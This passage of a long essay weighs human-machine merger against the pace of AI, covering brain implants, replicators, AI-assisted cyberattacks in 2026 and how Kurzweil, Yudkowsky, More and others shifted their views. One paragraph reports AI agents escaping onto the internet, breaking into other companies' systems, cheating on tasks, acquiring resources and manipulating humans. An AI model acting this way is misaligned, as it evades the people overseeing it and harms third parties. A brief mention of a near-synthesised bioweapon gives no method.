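The rows measure different things, so doublings in different rows are not equivalent. Doubling the number of electrodes might help a patient more than doubling the computing improves an AI. Still, most of the AI measures double in less than a year, while most of the brain measures take four years or more.

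The comparison looks worse for merger because implants need long trials. Neuralink's pivotal trial will follow its participants for 24 months after surgery. If AI keeps to its recent pace, the tasks it can finish will become 64 times as long in that time, and the cost of a given score will fall by a factor of 169. A regulator could shorten the trial, but a six-month trial cannot establish whether a device stays safe in the brain for two years.

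AI may also speed up work on the brain. Neural networks already decode patients' speech and trace the fly's neurons, which people used to trace slowly by hand. A much more capable AI might also redesign the electrodes and interpret signals that neuroscientists don't understand. But those improvements to brain interfaces would come after AI had become that capable, which is the order Yudkowsky expected.

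### Replicators

Joy thought molecular assemblers were quite likely by 2020. Nobody has built one, and no artificial nanomachine can copy itself in the natural environment. The devices that researchers call nanorobots are far simpler. In 2018, Suping Li and colleagues injected mice with folded tubes of DNA. The tubes opened on contact with a protein found in the blood vessels of tumours and released a drug that made the blood clot. They drift with the blood and have no motor, computer or radio, so they could not scan a brain or exchange signals with one.

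Self-replication has gone further in living material. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues described clumps of frog cells that swim about a dish and push loose cells into piles, some of which grow into new swimming clumps that do the same. The process normally died out after a generation or two, but a computer-designed shape kept it going somewhat longer. It also stops whenever the experimenters stop supplying loose cells. The Foresight guidelines recommend a similar dependence on outside supply for nanomachines.

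The closest thing to Drexler's unbeatable artificial bacteria is a mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made. Molecules such as proteins and DNA come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the predators and immune systems that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. Joy's fear of an uncontrolled replicator is therefore much more plausible in biology than in nanotechnology, because biology already has working machinery for replication.

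### Attack and defence in the cyberattacks of 2026

Kurzweil had used computer viruses to argue that defence can keep up with self-replicating attackers. AI has now changed both sides of that contest.

Hackers are using AI more and leaving more of the work to it. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests that they did. There were 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attacking in 13 of the 2025 cases (16 per cent) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45 per cent). Most of the others involved people using AI for help. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the cases since 2023. The compilers stress that they count published reports, and security firms have had more reason to look for AI each year. That might explain much of the rise in the total, but it is less convincing as an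 explanation for the rise in the share of attacks that AI helped carry out itself.

Defenders' gains are visible in the number of flaws they find. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious security flaws that notable organisations made public in June 2026, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The increase followed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort connected with the model. When a software maker finds and repairs a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the repair.

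Attackers have the advantage on the last condition. Publishing a repair reveals where the flaw was, and an AI can help turn that information into an attack before a hospital or a small business updates its computers. A surge in repairs may therefore increase the danger for the next few weeks before reducing it over the next few years. Equipment that nobody updates benefits least.

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The September poll was too early to capture attacks later in the autumn, and a survey of individuals is a poor way to detect damage to companies or power stations. On this evidence, AI made attackers faster and more numerous and helped defenders find far more flaws, but neither side had a clear advantage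 by September. This fits Kurzweil's view better than that of Joy, who had written that the new technologies would be too powerful to shield against in time.

Experience with software is a poor guide to defence against a plague. Software makers can send a repair to a billion machines overnight, but a vaccine must first be tested and manufactured, steps an attacker can skip. In January 2020 Moderna designed a vaccine against the new coronavirus within about two days of receiving its genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacture took up the rest of those eleven months, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved only about two days.

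### Daily use as a form of merger

Some people think the focus on electrodes overlooks a merger that has already happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that the merger had begun, and that becoming close to a chatbot might be one form of it. More people now fit his description, as near-daily use of AI has more than doubled in Epoch AI's surveys (Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

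Chalmers helped to write a respectable philosophical argument for this view. In 1998 he and Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he automatically trusts what it contains. By these criteria, a chatbot on a phone might be part of its user's mind too.

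Daily use also avoids the delay that defeated More's plan, because subscribers can use a new model the day it comes out, without surgery or a clinical trial. If merger means that human abilities rise as machines improve, this form of merger can keep pace.

The best evidence comes from AI companies. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently, according to EconoTimes. If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers were getting perhaps ten times as much done with AI's help, so the most productive AI researchers in the autumn of 2026 were people working with AI. Vinge had expected amplified humans to have this kind of lead at first.

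In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, because people overruled good advice and accepted bad advice. In chess, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had computers of their own in a 2005 online tournament, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner hardly helps them.

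Unlike a chatbot, Otto's notebook contains only what he put there and does nothing when he closes it. An AI keeps working without its user, and the same model serves millions of others. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million of the best AI agents at once, supplying as many hours of work as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so people could still, in principle, review all of that work, but doing so would take much of their time. The machines' share of the work will grow if costs keep falling.

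The condition that Otto trusts his notebook without a second thought is also awkward for anyone who hopes merger will protect people. A user who checks every answer is slow and remains separate from the AI, while one who stops checking comes closer both to having the AI as part of the mind and to the dependence that Kaczynski predicted. The company that runs the model can also change it, raise its price or withdraw it, which nobody could do to Otto's notebook without stealing it.

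## How the participants' positions changed by 2026

Kurzweil changed his forecast less than anyone else in the argument over Joy's essay. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both of his best-known dates. He told Science Friday that year that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, probably sooner, and that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the Singularity. The Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in September 2026 that he still held to both dates.

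### Kurzweil puts AI before merger

He did move merger, though.

| | Kurzweil in 2005 | Kurzweil from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes for human in conversation | 2029 | 2029, probably sooner |
| Nanobots begin to augment brains | 2020s | 2030s |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| What happens by then | A year's new computers are a billion times as powerful as all human brains | People become about a million times as intelligent |

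The ten-year delay for the nanobots is modest, but it changes the order of events. In 2005 Kurzweil expected people to start merging with machines before any machine could pass for human. In his new book, he predicts that AI will be "better than all humans" at every human skill by 2029, according to a review that Picciano quotes in *New Book*. In the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s and people connect their brains to it by 2045. In a TED talk reported by NAB Amplify, Kurzweil expected nanobots to make the connection sooner, in the 2030s. On either timeline, AI would surpass human skills before people connected their brains to it. He also expects people to design the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", a phrase from the book quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

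In 1999, Yudkowsky already expected superhuman AI to arrive before people could merge with machines, and he concluded that merger could not protect anybody from the first such AI. Kurzweil answered Joy in 2005 that AI would share our values because it would be us. On the new schedule, that cannot be true of the AI that helps to build the interfaces, because it would exist before the merger, so people would need another reason to trust it.

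Even the promised millionfold gain may be too small. It amounts to about 20 doublings in the 16 years from 2029 to 2045, so a person who achieved it would only keep level with a machine that matched a person in 2029 and doubled in ability every nine or ten months. The cost of a given level of AI performance has recently been halving about every three months. Cost is not the same as ability, but the comparison gives no reason to expect people to catch up.

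Kurzweil's view of relinquishment has hardly changed since he replied to Joy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Kurzweil did not sign it because he thought the criterion was too vague and that those who paused would fall behind those who did not. He preferred more tailored safety measures.

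He now advises Subsense, a company that hopes to use nanoparticles instead of surgical implants to communicate with the brain. But his latest defence of merger, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), doesn't depend on a device. He says that people have already put language and purpose into a machine. "It did not come from Mars", he adds, and he calls this a way of expanding who we are. This repeats his 2001 argument that machine intelligence derives from ours, and it has the same weakness. If building AI already counts as merging with it, merger is certain to succeed, but merger in that sense would not keep people safe.

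Fortune prints a reply from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who accepts for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the conscious parts of a brain. She still thinks that after too many changes the person who remains may be someone else, so people who enhance themselves radically may be ending their lives without knowing it. Her objection gets stronger as machines get faster, because keeping up with them takes more changes. It hardly applies to Kurzweil's looser kind of merger, in which people's brains change little.

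### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could turn the whole planet away from AI. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Nate Soares made this case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

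The book proposes that nobody be allowed to have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It also proposes outlawing the publication of research on more efficient AI methods. This is relinquishment in Joy's original sense, a limit on the pursuit of certain knowledge, and it is broader than the position Joy held by 2005.

Yudkowsky had shown in 2001 that a plan with a small chance of avoiding danger altogether can be far worse than one that accepts a moderate risk. But suppose that building AI carries a 95 per cent risk, and that a campaign to stop it has a 5 per cent chance of success and changes nothing if it fails. The campaign lowers the risk to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. He could therefore use the same arithmetic, and even keep his doubts about bans, and still arrive at the opposite policy.

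His argument for building AI before nanotechnology fails for the same reason. If *a* is the chance that AI destroys humanity and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does, building AI first raises the chance of survival by *n*(1 − *a*), which is close to zero when *a* is close to 1.

Yudkowsky's estimate of *a* rose because of how people came to build AI. Friendly AI was supposed to have a clean design that its makers understood. In a debate summarised in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky said the field went straight to black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody can follow. He thinks any superintelligence built that way would kill everyone, whether or not it resembles today's language models. Seeing how people handled black boxes has also made him much more pessimistic about people's chances of success with a transparent design.

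He has therefore given up at least three of his premises. He no longer expects that people clever enough to build AI will be careful enough to make it friendly, a hope that was already fading in 2008. He no longer dismisses a ban as pointless on the grounds that it would need everyone's consent. He has also changed his mind about whether it is safer to improve machines or people.

On the second point, he now relies on force. He said in the debate that if the United States and China agreed that nobody should build AI and North Korea defied them, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they were "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2002 for states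 that refused to restrict nanotechnology.

This is more realistic than asking six billion people to agree, but North Korea has nuclear weapons, and bombing it would require the kind of fear that Yudkowsky describes. His example also leaves out the hardest case, where the United States or China defects.

Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, raised a different objection in a conversation described in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. He argued that a pause makes it more likely that one superintelligence will dominate everything, which he regards as the greatest danger. A secret project could certainly get far ahead more easily if everyone else had stopped. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for a single dominant AI, which he called the Sysop. He now expects any superintelligence that people know how to build to be fatal, so he doesn't think having several would be better.

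### Enhancing people first

In 1999 Yudkowsky said he would rather trust an AI than an uploaded human, because a person who tried to become superintelligent would run a high risk of going insane. He now has "some hope" for making people more intelligent and none for AI built from scratch. His reason, according to Stellar Moments, is that many humans start out friendly and it is possible to tell whether someone has made them smarter, whereas getting a young AI to say the right things today does not show that it will be on our side when it is vastly smarter than we are.

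Yudkowsky's argument for enhancing humans is stronger about where enhancement starts than about how well its results can be tested. An enhanced human begins with ordinary human feelings and need not become vastly smarter than her friends in one step. But it is harder to test whether she is still kind than whether she has become cleverer, and she could hide it if she had become less kind.

He also described how a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could go further by modifying one of their number, watching what happened, and working carefully towards superintelligence, or at least towards solving AI alignment. This deals with the danger of insanity better than he allowed in 1999, because the ninety-nine unmodified uploads could notice it.

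The plan closely resembles den Otter's of 1999, which also depended on somebody holding AI back and which Yudkowsky had considered hopeless. He wants the halt because he still thinks AI would easily arrive first if nobody intervened.

A halt also changes what enhancement has to achieve. In 2001 Kurzweil dismissed genetic engineering as too slow, because an engineered child takes about 18 years to grow up. A halt would make that delay acceptable, and the new adults would only have to solve a problem that does not get harder while they study it. But the treaty would have to last for decades. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that every improvement in computers brings AI within reach of smaller groups, and he still thinks so. Stellar Moments reports his name for the trend, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. At that rate, it would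 fall by about 13 points during a twenty-year treaty.

### The extropians meet again

Yudkowsky said most of this in an online debate on 9 January 2026 with More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who had also been active on the extropians' mailing list. The debate was organised by the Human+ AI Project, a programme Vita-More runs, and had no moderator. Kurzweil opened the event by saying that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science can prove it.

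More's argument had barely changed since 2000. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might prevent it, so blocking AI would also lead to deaths. He also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a halt. The deaths during a halt would be a real harm, but Yudkowsky can accept that without giving up his argument. They count against a halt only if the alternative is reasonably safe, because nobody would be cured if the first superintelligence killed everyone.

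They therefore disagreed about how AI would behave. Max More found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories, but asked why several AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He expected them to make trade-offs or accept results that were good enough. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would treat people just as an AI with a single objective would. This is true if none of the thousand objectives concerns human welfare, which More doubted.

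Some evidence arrived that summer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. Swarms of them cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated humans. Models trained differently by two companies broke their limits in comparable ways, which counts against More's view. However, this behavior is still far from wanting everyone dead, and people did eventually shut the swarms down.

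More also said that language models were running out of good data and had done nothing truly novel, so they might not lead to superintelligence. Within the year, that judgement looked wrong. By November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Sandberg took a position between the other two. He thought messy systems with changeable goals are quite like human brains. Nobody can prove such systems safe, in his view, but several imperfect layers of protection might be enough, though he accepted that the layers would eventually fail. He said some threats, such as nuclear weapons, need top-down control, while companies and friendly hackers can contain others, such as computer viruses. AI, he said, may lie in between. He took treaties seriously, because even dull bureaucratic ones change how states behave. But AI is becoming smaller and more efficient,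 which makes it harder to monitor than a uranium enrichment plant.

Sandberg told the others that he had nearly synthesised a biological weapon with a language model's help. He showed the work to a biosecurity researcher, who was dismissive at first but went pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading. Nobody can judge how near he came without more details, but he was describing the danger that had worried Joy most at Stanford, a lone person with enough knowledge to start a plague. In 2000 More had declined to discuss genetic engineering because he thought the danger insignificant.

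Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI instead of fearing it. She also proposed what she called bilateral alignment, in which people give some weight to the machines' preferences. She argued that nobody wants to trade with a partner who takes every dime on the table. She also thought perfect agreement was unnecessary, since the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and yet "We're not aligned". She complains on her project's page that Yudkowsky's metaphors present a possibility as an inevitability.

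Trade requires both sides to have something to offer, which people may not have once machines do everything better. Merging with machines could give people something to offer, but only if they keep up with the machines. A Mindplex writer firmly in the pro-AI camp reports the suggestion that people who augment their brains might evolve alongside the technology, and says Yudkowsky remained sceptical. The article cites no estimate of how fast they would evolve, and More gave none in 2000.

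### Joy's near silence on AI

Joy seems to have said very little in public about AI since 2005. In a TED talk a few years after his essay, he discussed technologies that inspired him as well as those that worried him. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, sums up the talk as a call to proceed with caution, because we can't pick the future but can steer it. Danaylov, who ran a podcast about the Singularity, had been trying unsuccessfully to interview Joy.

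The most relevant of Joy's later remarks come from an October 2011 conversation with Hillis, published as Scientific American's *The Coming Entanglement* (2012). Hillis said that technology had become too complicated for anyone, even an expert, to understand completely. Joy added that people were still responsible for these systems, although they could not predict the results of anything they did to them. He then rejected his own 2000 proposal that scientists adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath, saying that such an oath would not work because "you can't do nothing".

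The two men had been working a little on a simpler, slower network that would run beside the Internet and survive if it failed. It would deliberately waste capacity, for example by sending the same message three times by different routes. Joy admitted that the market does not pay for this sort of reliability, and that people would soon forget even a disaster and return to their old habits. Although they were discussing networks, a backup that people understand is also a decent answer to the dependence Kaczynski described, in which switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

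By about 2017 Joy was on the board of a battery company. Gardels introduced him as the man who had written the *Wired* essay, but interviewed him only about energy. Joy described climate change as "a desperate race against time". When Kurzweil republished his and Joy's article on the 1918 influenza virus in December 2020, it was Kurzweil who added a new warning that society must police the power of accelerating technology and watch how easily people can get hold of it.

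### Musk, Altman and the return of the race

Far wealthier people took up the argument for merger. In 2016, the year he founded Neuralink, Elon Musk told a technology conference that even a benevolent superintelligence would leave humans so far behind that they would be like house cats. He proposed giving the brain a digital layer. At Neuralink's first public presentation in 2019, he said that a fast enough link between brain and computer would let people "go along for the ride" and have the option of merging with AI.

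Musk makes the argument Hawking made in 2001, but where Hawking compared rates of improvement, Musk is concerned with how slowly information leaves a human head. A company can raise that speed once, perhaps enormously, but the connected machine keeps improving afterwards. Even if Musk is right that the connection is the bottleneck, a faster one would not keep people level with AI unless the brain had something to add at the new speed.

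Altman gave his reasons in a 2017 essay, also called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and thought a merge was probably the best case because it would put everyone on one team. Max More had promised the same thing in 2000. But people already belong to one species and still fight each other, so a merged humanity would need another reason to act as a team.

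Altman drew on his work at OpenAI to argue in the essay that AI would advance quickly. Hardware was improving exponentially, the number of clever people working on AI was growing exponentially too, and he warned that "Double exponential functions get away from you fast". Multiplying two exponentials produces another exponential, not a double exponential. If hardware doubles every 18 months and the number of researchers every three years, their product doubles every year. That is still very fast, but it describes progress only in AI. Altman gave no comparable reason to expect brain interfaces to speed up, so his argument makes merger more urgent and less likely to arrive in time. At least More saw that people would have to absorb advances as quickly as machines made them. Altman avoided this difficulty by counting close friendship with a chatbot as a possible merge.

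He is nevertheless a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of the brain-interface company Merge Labs. In January 2026, OpenAI joined the company's first funding round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending that much on computing and infrastructure every two or three days.

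OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to use AI, and gives Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human ability, agency and experience. It does not mention a race or a conflict between species. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research and to infer what users intend from limited and noisy signals. This may well produce a better interface, but it makes progress towards merging with machines depend on progress in AI, as Kurzweil's 2024 book does.

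Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more explicitly that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without the "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and that limiting AI instead would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. The argument depends on acceleration because ordinary progress in brain interfaces has been too slow.

Recent critics have mostly attacked other parts of the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that advocates of merger present it as inevitable and assume it will happen to everyone. Torres (2026) asks in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* who will own the computers that run uploaded minds, and argues that the billionaires who control the technology will never let the masses join them. Torres adds that uploads would be a new species, able to share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between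 individuals blurred.

The prediction about billionaires is stated too confidently, since companies usually make more money by selling a technology widely, and Altman's chatbots are already cheap. The question about ownership is much harder to answer. An upload would need somebody's computer to move, think or continue to exist, and the computer's owner could charge for every second. Moravec had expected robots to price biological humans out of existence, and an upload that could not pay its bills would be no safer.
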